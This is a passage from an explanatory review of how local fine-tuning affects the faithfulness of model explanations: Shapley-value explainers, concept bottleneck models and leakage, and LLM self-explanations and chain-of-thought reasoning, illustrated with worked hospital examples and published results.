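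Exact Shapley values would achieve the lowest loss. For patient A, H is 1 and the limit is √4.5, or 2.12, which equals the distance between (3.0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). A hospital could recompute the loss on its own records, using the new classifier to supply v. In a real classifier the inputs interact, so the lowest loss is above zero and unknown, and it can change with the update. A sharp rise in the loss would still be a strong warning.

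The guarantee covers only the version of the classifier that supplied v. If a hospital retrains the explainer but keeps the old surrogate, the new explainer will still explain the old classifier. Its loss will be low, and nothing in training will reveal the mismatch. The same thing happens when an explainer learns from stored attributions that nobody has recomputed for the new classifier.

### Explainers that estimate their own reliability

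A trained explainer can be wrong even when nobody has updated the classifier. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. The explainer missed the words "not amazing", which a slower and more accurate method identified as a reason for the negative classification.

Two ways to find such failures have been proposed. One is to train several explainers from different random seeds and measure how much their attributions for a record differ. The other is to train another model to predict the explainer's error. When the difference or the predicted error is high, the software computes attributions from the classifier and combines them with the explainer's.

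Neither measure is designed to detect an outdated explainer, and both would probably miss one. Several explainers trained on the old classifier would give the same attributions for patient A, because each had learned (3.0, 0). The error-predicting model would also have learned from the old version's attributions. If the software computed new attributions for patient A and averaged them equally with the explainer's, it would show (2.25, 0.75), halfway between the outdated and current values.

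### The cost of retraining

Retraining the explainer after every update solves the problem, but it can take much longer than a site expects. Covert and colleagues needed about 19 hours to train an explainer for ImageNette, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, and about 60 hours for MURA, a set of X-rays of bones and joints. Those times exclude training the surrogate, which took 50 epochs, twice as many as the classifier. They used two consumer graphics cards released in 2018, so current hardware would be faster.

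A hospital that fine-tuned its classifier in an afternoon might well put off a job that long, especially because the old explainer still runs without errors and produces plausible maps.

Training a separate explainer saves time only if the site needs many explanations between updates. Jethani and colleagues trained an explainer for ImageNette in 146 minutes, after which it explained 1,000 images in about two seconds. KernelSHAP, a standard method that estimates Shapley values for one record at a time, took 1,090 minutes for the same number, so training the explainer saves time after about 135 images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training took 694 minutes and saves time after about 1,530 images. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *OperatorSHAP*, a method for physical simulations, see the greatest need for fast explanations where a model has many users or staff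 monitor it continuously.

Some sites have options that take less computation. For tables of numbers, Jethani and colleagues used explainers with only two or three small layers, which a hospital could probably retrain quickly. For images, their method remained competitive with other explanation methods when they trained it on 10% of the ImageNette data. GradCAM needs no trained explainer and took less than half a minute for 1,000 images, so a site could show GradCAM maps from the new classifier until the new explainer is ready.

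### Explainers attached to the classifier

Some designs tie the explainer to the classifier, which seems to remove the risk that the explainer will no longer match the classifier after fine-tuning. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) describes one such design, AutoGnothi, which keeps the classifier frozen and adds a small side network that uses the classifier's internal features at each layer to produce Shapley values. For a medium-sized vision transformer on ImageNette, the side network had 2.4 million trainable weights, compared with 105 million for the separate explainer of Covert and colleagues. It also took 77% less memory to train and did slightly better on insertion and deletion tests.

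The design relies on the classifier staying frozen. If a hospital fine-tunes the classifier, the side network keeps its old weights but may receive different features. The result depends on which layers the hospital trains.

Suppose the two-feature classifier has an internal layer with h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and its last layer computes 2·h1 + 0·h2. The side network has learned to return (2·h1, 0). If the hospital fine-tunes only the last layer so that it computes h1 + h2, the internal features stay the same, so the side network still returns (3.0, 0) for patients A and B, as a separate explainer would.

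If the hospital trains only the internal layer, h1 might become (x1 + x2)/2, which gives the same new scores. For patient B, h1 is now −0.25, so the side network returns (−0.5, 0). This explanation has changed with the update and sums to the new score, but both contributions are wrong: the laboratory value's should be +1.5, not −0.5, and the marker's should be −2, not 0. A hospital that saw the explanation change might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the explainer still matched the classifier.

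Explainers that Monteiro Paes and colleagues use for language models carry the same risk because they apply a fixed formula to the model's internal representation of each word.

The classifier and explainer can instead be trained together, but when *Gnothi Seauton* tested this, accuracy fell by 4.0% and the explanations got worse, because the two tasks required conflicting changes to the shared weights. *Gnothi Seauton* also objects that joint training may produce a different model from the one people wanted explained. This objection matters less for a site that fine-tunes anyway, since the new model is the one it needs to explain. The more practical course is to fine-tune the classifier first, freeze it again and then retrain the side networks, including the one that serves as the surrogate. No published test of AutoGnothi seems to cover this sequence.

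*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) introduced ViaSHAP, a network that outputs one attribution per input and sums them to get its prediction. Additivity therefore holds by construction, and any update to the prediction also updates the explanation. However, the attributions are Shapley values only because training minimises a Shapley term, similar to FastSHAP's loss, as well as the label error. Local fine-tuning on labels alone would drop the Shapley term. The network could then return (2.5, 0.5) for patient A, or any other pair that sums to 3.0, because the label error depends only on the sum. A site can avoid this by keeping the Shapley term, which needs only the model and local records.

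### Old explanations in a fraud detector

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how well old explanations describe a newer model. It used isolation forests to detect fraudulent card transactions. An isolation forest splits records at random until each one stands alone, and flags records that need few splits as anomalies. The explanation method, ExIFFI, scores each input feature based on the splits that isolated the record.

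Ozechi trained one forest on the earliest 354,324 transactions and kept it unchanged. The later transactions formed four consecutive periods of 59,054 each, with a retrained forest for each period. Ozechi tested explanations with a form of deletion test, replacing an explanation's five highest-ranked inputs with their median values and measuring how much the current forest's anomaly score changed.

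Replacing the five inputs listed in the current forest's own explanation changed the forest's score by about 4% on average. Replacing the five listed in the old forest's explanation changed it by about 3%, which was 72% to 77% of the new explanation's effect. Replacing five random inputs changed it by 0.2%. The old explanations therefore still identified inputs that mattered, but less accurately than the new ones, and the gap did not grow over the four periods.

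Age may not account for the whole gap. Isolation forests are random, so two forests trained on the same transactions would also give somewhat different explanations, and Ozechi does not report that comparison. It is also unclear how much training data the old and new forests shared. According to the methods section, each retrained forest used one period only, but according to the results, the comparison used forests trained on all data up to that period. If the second description is right, the old forest's training data made up 86% of the new forest's in the first period and 60% in the last, which would help the old explanations match the new forest.

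The effects are also small in absolute terms. The forests had 376 inputs, and the top five received less than a fifth of the credit. A lender that showed a customer five reasons from either explanation would leave out most of what determined the score.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to local fine-tuning. An isolation forest is an anomaly detector that learns without labels, and Ozechi retrained the forests from scratch instead of fine-tuning them. The work is a single-author preprint covering one dataset and one explanation method. Tests also found no sign that the relationship between the inputs and fraud had changed over time. At a new hospital, the relationship between inputs and outcomes often changes, and old explanations could then become much more outdated.

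## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its label only from scores for named concepts, such as an effusion (fluid around the lungs) on a chest X-ray. It has no separate explainer to go out of date, because its explanation is a step in the prediction. If x is the image, ĉ the concept scores and ŷ the predicted label,

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is the concept predictor and f is the label head, often a single layer of weights, which computes the label from the predicted concepts. The X-ray model by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, did not compute its grade from its findings.

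Training requires a concept label c for each image as well as the ordinary label y. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the loss for training both parts together as

loss = λ·L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)

where L_c is the error in the concepts, L_y is the error in the label, and λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is zero, the model trains like any other network, and nothing ties a score to its name.

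Local records usually contain outcomes but no concept labels, because an expert would have to read every image to provide them. A hospital that fine-tunes the whole model on such records is training with λ = 0.

### How a score can lose its meaning

After label-only fine-tuning, the classifier still computes its prediction from the concept scores, so the explanation and the prediction formally agree. But the training labels do not determine what the scores measure. If training swapped what the "effusion" and "enlarged heart" units measured, and also swapped their weights in the head, every prediction would stay the same but both names would be wrong. A complete swap is unlikely because fine-tuning starts from units that measure the right things, but a partial change is plausible.

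Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will need intensive care, using effusion as its only concept. Let e be 1 if the X-ray shows fluid. Let m be 1 if staff took it at the bedside with a portable machine, which leaves a marker on the image. In the vendor's version, with σ as the logistic function,

effusion score = σ(4e − 2)

label score = 4 × effusion score − 2

At the local hospital, the patients X-rayed at the bedside are exactly those who go on to intensive care. Fine-tuning on intensive-care labels alone might change the effusion score to σ(2e + 4m − 3) and leave the head unchanged. If the hospital also had some concept labels, training would have to keep the effusion score on the correct side of 0.5. The score might then become σ(3.4e + 2.6m − 3), with a head that predicts intensive care whenever the score exceeds 0.2. The table gives the effusion scores for 100 local patients.

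| Patients | Number | Vendor's version | Fine-tuned with some concept labels | Fine-tuned on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, bedside | 30 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fluid, X-ray department | 20 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| No fluid, bedside | 20 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| No fluid, X-ray department | 30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For a bedside patient without fluid, label-only fine-tuning raises the effusion score from 0.12 to 0.73 and the probability of intensive care from 0.18 to 0.72. The prediction is now right, but the reason shown on screen is an effusion that the patient doesn't have. This change in the score's meaning differs from what researchers usually call concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

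### Leakage

Leakage is information in the concept scores that helps to predict the label but does not come from the concepts themselves. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label, c the true concepts and ĉ the model's scores. In the example, knowing whether a patient has fluid leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about intensive care. The vendor's scores remove none of it, so their leakage is zero. Both fine-tuned versions give each of the four groups a different score, which removes all the uncertainty, so their leakage is 0.97 bits. The version trained with concept labels leaks just as much, although its effusion scores are all on the correct side of 0.5.

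Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head would stop the leakage in that version. It would not help the version trained on labels alone, because the rounded effusion score there is 1 for every bedside patient and 0 for everyone else. Parisini and colleagues state that models with binary concepts cannot leak, but they mean models whose concept predictor learned only from concept labels.

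To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the scores, then compare their errors. In simulations with 500 to 10,000 records, the estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, though a few were negative, which leakage cannot be. A hospital with a few dozen concept-labelled images would probably get a very rough estimate.

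A low leakage score is not enough to show that the concepts explain the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for an energy-based concept model, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. The energy-based model scores so low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

High label accuracy is even weaker evidence about the concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave image classifiers random strings of letters as concept names, and the classifiers still reached over 85% accuracy on a 100-class task. Both g and f were linear in those models, so together they formed one linear classifier that worked the same whatever the concepts were. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also found that accuracy rose as the number of random concept vectors increased.

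Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against eliminating leakage because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts. The example supports part of his case, since effusion alone predicts intensive care for only 60 of the 100 patients. But he also expects a useful model to score its concepts accurately, and the version trained on labels alone does not. If the hospital knows what information is missing, it can add "X-rayed at the bedside" as a second named concept. The head could then predict every outcome correctly without a false effusion score.

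### Experiments on concept models under distribution shift

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, December 2024) was an early attempt to adapt concept models to new data. Its method, CONDA, uses unlabelled images from the new setting, with provisional labels from classifiers built on a large frozen image model. CONDA first adjusts the concept predictor until the concept scores for each class are distributed much as they were in the old data. It then retrains the head and adds a few new concepts.

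One concept model's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 32.0% on bird photographs with changed backgrounds, and CONDA raised it to 60.7%. On tissue images from new hospitals, CONDA raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for two kinds of concept model and lowered it by 2.5 points for another.

After adaptation to the bird photographs, land concepts counted as evidence for "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as a sign that the explanations had adapted to the new data. The explanation may well be faithful, but the model is still using the background to identify the bird. Adjusting the concept predictor is more worrying, because no concept labels constrain it. If effusions really were rarer among local pneumonia patients than among the vendor's, matching the old distribution would raise the local effusion scores and hide the difference.

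The method in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the concept predictor unchanged and uses a few labelled images per class to find concepts whose scores behave differently in the new setting. It sets the score to zero for concepts that are unreliable for most classes, and doubles the score for concepts that are normally a strong sign of a class but have become unstable. The paper compares this with fine-tuning on the same images, with eight per class for skin and four per class for white blood cells. VGG16 and ResNet34 are image networks, and the figures are accuracies.

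| Task and network | Old images: original model | Old images: fine-tuned | Old images: training-free | New images: original model | New images: fine-tuned | New images: training-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, VGG16 | 75.3% | 61.4% | 74.4% | 65.7% | 69.7% | 70.4% |
| Blood cells, VGG16 | 99.7% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 75.1% | 86.9% | 76.1% |
| Blood cells, ResNet34 | 99.8% | 63.0% | 99.8% | 37.4% | 75.7% | 55.0% |

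Fine-tuning was much better on these new blood-cell images but lost accuracy on the old ones. That loss may not matter to a hospital that will never see the old kind of image. He et al. also argue that fine-tuning on image labels alone can make the concepts less faithful. This is plausible, but they did not measure concept accuracy on the new images. Their evidence that their method improves faithfulness is a set of heatmaps.

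Because the head is linear, doubling a concept's score has the same effect as doubling its weight, and setting the score to zero has the same effect as deleting the weight. The method is therefore a crude way of updating the head. If the screen still shows the original scores, a doctor may think a concept contributed to the label when the head no longer uses it.

Cho, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tree of Concepts*, avoid the shortage of concept labels by defining concepts as rules. They train a small decision tree on early records and then freeze it. Each leaf of the tree is a concept, defined by a rule such as a certain age range combined with a high laboratory value. A neural network learns to predict a patient's leaf, and a head predicts the outcome from that prediction. Since the frozen tree can assign any new patient to a leaf, it provides concept labels for every update without manual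 labelling.

They updated the model through successive age groups or admission years in three health datasets. When they removed the concept loss, the network's agreement with the tree fell from 0.89 to 0.60. (The paper's table describes this as setting λ to 0. In the paper's formula, that would remove the label loss instead, but the results fit only the removal of the concept loss.) This is the closest published test of label-only updating, and it suggests that such updating can greatly reduce agreement. Removing the concept loss also slightly lowered the AUROC for heart disease in the current age group, from 0.85 to 0.82, so training on concept labels need not reduce accuracy.

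The size of the damage is hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues do not say whether they removed the concept loss from the start or only in later updates. If the network never learned the concepts, the result does not show how quickly fine-tuning erodes them. The heart disease data had 180 training records and each leaf of the tree needed at least 50, so there could be at most three concepts, and some agreement would occur by chance.

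The method also relied on replay, which mixes stored records from earlier periods into each update. When predicting deaths in intensive care, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 on earlier admission years with replay and 0.57 without. XGBoost, an ordinary tree-based model, reached 0.76 with replay and 0.72 without. A hospital that fine-tunes a bought model often has no access to the vendor's records, so it could have to work without replay, the condition in which this method did worst.

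### Three ways to update

A hospital mainly has to decide which parts to train and whether to pay for concept labels. In the example, the options compare as follows.

| | Train only the label head | Train everything, with some concept labels | Train everything on labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Label accuracy after a radiologist corrects every effusion score | 60% | 60% | 60% |
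| Leakage | 0 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |

Training only the head needs no concept labels and leaves the concept predictor unchanged. The weight of each concept can still change, so any display of the concepts' contributions has to use the new head. This option cannot repair a concept predictor that makes errors on local images. In the blood-cell experiment, for instance, cytoplasm that was mostly blue in the old images looked pink in the new ones. The head may also learn to exploit leakage already in the vendor's scores.

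Training the whole model with some concept labels can correct such errors while keeping the concept names roughly accurate. Labeling requires experts' time, and the model may overfit if the sample is small. Concept labels limit leakage but don't necessarily prevent it (see the 80% in the table).

Training everything on labels alone takes little effort and probably gives the best local predictions when the concepts leave out something important. But nobody can then assume that the concept names still apply, so a hospital that does this should probably stop displaying the concepts until it has checked them.

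Fine-tuning the head first seems the most sensible default. If the concept scores then turn out poor on local images, the hospital has a good reason to collect concept labels.

### Checking the concepts

General faithfulness tests can show whether the predicted label depends on a concept's score, but not whether the score measures that concept. The most direct check is to have experts label the concepts in a small local sample without seeing the model's scores, then compare their labels with the scores. If the scores for a concept are correct on 45 of 50 images, the estimated accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

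The choice of images matters as much as the number. If fluid and bedside X-rays coincide in 95% of local patients, a random sample of 50 will contain only two or three patients who have one without the other. Only those patients can show whether the effusion score now tracks bedside X-rays instead of fluid. A hospital that suspects a particular marker should include patients who have the marker but not the concept, and patients who have the concept but not the marker. It should also score the same images with the old version to see whether the update caused the errors.

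Concept accuracy misses leakage when the scores stay on the correct side of 0.5, so the other check, called an intervention, is to correct a concept score by hand and see how the label changes. If the head uses the concepts as intended, replacing wrong scores with the true values should make the labels more accurate on average. In the example, correcting every effusion score lowers label accuracy from 100% to 60% in the version trained on labels alone, and from 80% to 60% in the version trained with concept labels, where no score was on the wrong side of 0.5. Correcting one concept at a time can show which score carries the extra information.

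The check works best when each concept is a single number. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested models that represent each concept as a vector computed partly from the image. These concept embedding models handle missing concepts well. With only a quarter of the usual concepts for identifying birds, one reached 74.4% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for a plain concept bottleneck. But correcting a concept only selects its "present" or "absent" vector, and both vectors still carry other information from the image.

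Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then added random black and white specks to the images. After they corrected every concept, the plain model was as accurate on the noisy images as on the clean ones, because its head received the same numbers for both. The embedding model was still much less accurate on the noisy images. They call this leakage poisoning, because information that helped the model on familiar images reduces its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

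Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part and an image-specific part, and multiplies the second part by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's predicted probability and H is binary entropy in bits. At a probability of 0.9 the model keeps 53% of the image-specific part, and at 0.5 it keeps none. This made corrections far more effective on noisy images. Without corrections, accuracy on the bird task with 5% noise was still only 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the embedding model.

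These experiments did not involve fine-tuning, and added noise is a crude substitute for images from a new hospital, but the results affect how a hospital should interpret the hand-correction check. In a plain bottleneck, once every concept is corrected, the image no longer influences the prediction, so any remaining errors come from the head or from missing concepts. In an embedding model, errors could also come from the image-specific part of the vectors, and the hospital would need to test on both familiar and local images to identify the cause.

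## Written explanations after training on labels alone

A language model can write a label and a reason for it in the same reply. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it does not have to compute the label from the reason, so training on labels alone does even less to keep the two consistent. Hospitals and banks often have thousands of past records with outcomes but no written reasons, so many will probably train this way.

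### What the loss covers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If x is the record, y the label and r the reason, the probability of the whole reply splits in one of two ways:

label first: P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

reason first: P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

Training on labels alone minimises −log P(y | x), which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. If the label comes first, this loss does not depend on the explanation that follows. A model that wrote a random sentence after each correct label would have the same loss as one that wrote an accurate reason.

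If the model writes its reason before the label, it is used differently from how it was trained. It learned to predict the label from the record alone, but now it writes a reason first and then picks a label using both the record and the reason. The loss doesn't directly train either step. The site could instead have the model write reasons during training and compute the loss on the labels that follow. That would train how the model picks labels but not how it writes reasons, and the model could lower the loss by ignoring the reasons.

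Training on labels alone can still change the written reasons, because the same weights produce the reasons and the labels. But the loss depends only on the labels, so it doesn't train the reasons to be accurate.

Suppose a language model changes in the same way as the two-feature classifier. Before fine-tuning, it gives patient B a positive label and correctly cites the high laboratory value. Afterwards, it gives a negative label because of the low care-pathway marker. If the model writes the label first, it might then give a new reason that fits the negative label but is wrong, such as that the laboratory value is only slightly raised.

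A model that writes the reason first might repeat that the laboratory value is high and then give a negative label, a contradiction a doctor could notice. Or writing that reason might lead the model to give a positive label again, undoing what it had learned from the local records.

### The self-consistency test

The usual way to test a written explanation is to make the change it implies and ask the model again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) calls this a self-consistency check. In the paper's example, Llama 2 rejects a job applicant. The tester asks for a small edit to the résumé that would change the answer, and the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. When the tester submits the edited résumé in a new session, the model accepts the applicant, so the explanation passes.

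The tester has to start a new session. In the original conversation, the model might accept the applicant only because the tester had just asked for an edit that would lead to acceptance.

Madsen and colleagues tested three styles of explanation. A counterfactual explanation edits the text so that the label should change. An attribution-style explanation lists the words the model needs to decide, and the tester blanks them out. In a redaction, the model blanks out those words itself. For the last two styles, the model may answer "unknown", so it does not have to guess when the words are missing. The test needs only the model's replies, so a site can use it without access to the weights.

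The results depended on the model, the task and the style of explanation. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, attributions for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. With the largest Llama 2 model, counterfactuals worked only on film reviews.

A site can conclude less from a failed check than from a passed one. Madsen and colleagues point out that a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. The label can also stay the same when an input that matters is reset to its baseline. For patient A, resetting either input leaves the label positive, so an explanation that names one input fails, although that input accounts for half the score. For patient B, resetting the marker raises the new score from −0.5 to 1.5 and changes the label, so an explanation that names the marker passes.

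### Faithfulness after label-only training

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) used this test to compare models before and after training on labels alone. The models were Tulu-2 7B and 13B, versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to follow instructions, with about 7 and 13 billion weights. The three tasks were to decide whether a social media post is positive or negative (Sentiment140), whether one sentence implies another (SNLI), and which of four topics a news title belongs to (AGNews).

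For each task, the researchers trained some models on about 50,000 correct labels and others on explanations they had constructed. When tested, each model gave its label first and then an explanation in which it could name, blank out or change only one word. The score is the share of explanations whose edit changed the label in a new session. Each cell in the table gives the score for the original model, then after training on labels, then after training on explanations.

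| Model and style | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, attribution | 0.120 / 0.126 / 0.300 | 0.199 / 0.161 / 0.457 | 0.248 / 0.127 / 0.199 |
| 7B, redaction | 0.102 / 0.099 / 0.271 | 0.244 / 0.282 / 0.355 | 0.237 / 0.136 / 0.323 |
| 7B, counterfactual | 0.173 / 0.129 / 0.241 | 0.076 / 0.079 / 0.170 | 0.087 / 0.035 / 0.249 |
| 13B, attribution | 0.140 / 0.141 / 0.255 | 0.177 / 0.182 / 0.299 | 0.185 / 0.099 / 0.281 |
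| 13B, redaction | 0.110 / 0.080 / 0.204 | 0.317 / 0.335 / 0.306 | 0.149 / 0.077 / 0.265 |
| 13B, counterfactual | 0.303 / 0.270 / 0.595 | 0.243 / 0.216 / 0.192 | 0.049 / 0.027 / 0.417 |

Training on labels alone raised accuracy on every task, from 0.71–0.82 to about 0.9, but lowered 12 of the 18 faithfulness scores. On AGNews, all six scores fell by 43% to 60%, with the attribution score dropping from 0.248 to 0.127 in the 7B model and from 0.185 to 0.099 in the 13B model. On SNLI, four of the six scores rose, by at most 0.038. Doi and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the smallest differences, such as 0.140 against 0.141, are probably noise.

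The drops in score on AGNews are too large to be noise, but they have two possible causes. The models may have become worse at naming the word that mattered, or the labels may have become harder to change, because a better classifier can often recognise a topic from several words without relying on any one of them. In the second case, the score would fall even if the models named the most important word as often as before.

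To separate these causes, a tester needs to know how often blanking out the best possible word would change the label. On Sentiment140, Doi and colleagues report a rate of 0.342 for the original 7B model and 0.304 for the original 13B model. Even a perfect one-word explanation would therefore have failed about two-thirds of the time, and the 7B model's score of 0.120 is about a third of its maximum. The paper doesn't report this maximum for the models trained on labels. A hospital that runs the test before and after an update should compute it for both versions.

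The low limit is partly due to the prompt, which made the models choose one of the task's labels even when the important word was missing. A model that guessed the original label without that word would fail. Madsen and colleagues, by contrast, allowed the answer "unknown".

### Training on explanations built from the model's behaviour

Doi and colleagues had no correct explanations to train on, so they built approximate ones from each model's own predictions. They computed comprehensiveness by blanking out one word at a time and measuring how much the probability of the predicted label fell. The word that caused the largest fall became the attribution-style explanation, and the text with that word blanked out became the redaction. For the counterfactual, they asked the model for a replacement word that would suit the second most probable label. They then trained the model to give these explanations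 after its own predictions, computing the loss only on the explanation.

This training raised 15 of the 18 scores and more than doubled some of them. The improvement in attributions also carried over to other tasks. A 13B model trained on Sentiment140 explanations improved by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AGNews. Redactions and counterfactuals transferred much less well. When Doi and colleagues let the models list as many words as they liked on Sentiment140, the attribution score rose from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model.

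Some of the gains are hard to interpret because accuracy fell. After training on attributions, accuracy on AGNews went from 0.750 to 0.532 in the 7B model and from 0.815 to 0.597 in the 13B model, although Doi and colleagues say that it did not drop significantly. A less certain classifier may change its label more easily when a word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score without better explanations. The evidence from Sentiment140 is cleaner because attribution training raised accuracy there, from 0.737 to 0.804 in the 7B model, while the faithfulness score rose from 0.120 to 0.300.

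The comparison is also weaker for redactions and counterfactuals, because Doi and colleagues excluded replies that broke the instructions. On Sentiment140, the original 7B model produced only 886 usable redactions from 5,000 posts, compared with 4,706 after training, so the two scores cover very different sets of posts. Exclusion matters little for attributions, where the counts were 4,600 before training and 4,952 after.

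The constructed explanations describe the model before it is trained on them, and that training can change its predictions, so some explanations may be out of date by the time the model has learned to write them. A hospital would presumably fine-tune on local labels first, build explanations from the fine-tuned model, train it on those, and then check that its predicted labels had not changed. Doi and colleagues trained separate models on labels and on explanations, so they did not test this sequence.

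The computing time is modest. For the 7B model, building the training explanations took about 21 hours of graphics-card time, and training took about 8. But Doi and colleagues also mixed in 10,000 examples from the model's original instruction training to prevent forgetting, and a site that buys a model often can't get those examples.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may give better explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran the counterfactual version of the test on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to over 70 billion weights. The share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. They did not fine-tune these models, so their results don't show whether label-only training still lowers faithfulness in larger ones.

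Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its reasons before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked. But they changed the label less often, so a prompt that makes explanations look better can make them less faithful.

### When the reason comes before the answer

Many sites ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement* (Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how label-only training affects the quality of this reasoning. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on four sets of multiple-choice questions, computing the loss only on the text of the correct option, and then asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering.

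A larger model, Llama 3 70B, scored each explanation for coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy. For every question, Villa-Arenas and colleagues compared 16 explanations from the fine-tuned model with 16 from the original. The last two columns give the share of comparisons that the fine-tuned model won minus the share that it lost, in percentage points. Villa-Arenas and colleagues developed the remedy themselves.

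| Questions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, with remedy | Wins minus losses, labels only | Wins minus losses, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 47.1% | 47.7% | 51.1% | −15.6 | −4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 76.4% | 81.0% | 82.0% | −26.4 | +3.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 41.4% | 45.2% | 46.6% | −30.9 | +6.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 71.7% | 87.4% | 87.0% | −23.3 | −7.0 |

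Accuracy rose on all four datasets, though hardly at all on AQuA-RAT, while the judged quality of the explanations fell by 15.6 to 30.9 points. These figures are weak evidence about faithfulness, which Villa-Arenas and colleagues distinguish from what they measured. If fine-tuning had taught the model a crude shortcut, an accurate description of that shortcut would score badly for depth, and a well-argued textbook answer would score well even though it misdescribed how the model reached its prediction.

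The remedy needs labels but no written explanations. The fine-tuned model answers each question four times and explains each answer. If all four answers are right, the highest-scored explanation becomes the preferred example and a lower-scored one becomes the rejected example. If only some are wrong, the preferred explanation comes from a right answer and the rejected one from a wrong answer. If all four are wrong, the original model receives the correct answer and writes an argument for it, which becomes the preferred example. The fine-tuned model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred texts more probable and rejected ones less probable.

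The remedy recovered most or all of the lost quality, but a site that cares about faithfulness should be wary of the third case, in which the model learns from arguments that another model wrote to support an answer it already had. Such arguments can be persuasive without describing how either model would reach that answer.

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured whether the answer depended on the reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, everyday reading comprehension and school mathematics. Only the mathematics set included reasoning steps, because training on the answers alone had not improved accuracy there. They used three tests:

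- Early termination cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and asks for an answer. If the answer is the same as before, the missing steps probably did not affect it.
- Filler substitution replaces the later steps with dots, and the same interpretation applies.
- Paraphrasing rewords the later steps. Here an unchanged answer counts in favour of the reasoning, since the answer should depend on the meaning and not the wording.

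After training on reading comprehension or on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, Llama's answers generally depended less on its reasoning in the first two tests and more on the wording of that reasoning in the third. This happened with both small and large adapters. Fine-tuning barely changed the results for GPT-4, which Lobo and colleagues attribute to its size. Another possible reason is that GPT-4's answers depended little on its reasoning even before fine-tuning, when removing steps seldom changed them.

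The decline in Llama is roughly what one would expect from the loss. Training on answers alone teaches a model to answer without reasoning, so cutting the reasoning should affect its answers less afterwards. The written steps may still be correct, but someone who finds an error in them can't conclude that the answer is wrong.

One of their examples was a question about a man with a painful eye. The original Llama model concluded in its reasoning that he had herpes simplex keratitis, partly by describing a photograph it had not seen, but then chose herpes zoster keratitis as its answer. The fine-tuned version repeated in step after step that his symptoms were serious and needed immediate attention. Its reasoning was worse, but a doctor would notice at once that it was empty, whereas it would take more careful reading to notice that the original model had argued fluently for a diagnosis it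 didn't choose.

Training directly for faithful reasoning has had mixed results. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on selected examples of faithful reasoning sometimes helped GPT-3.5 but left Llama 3 8B below the baseline on two datasets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the fine-tuning raised faithfulness but cut accuracy by about 20%.

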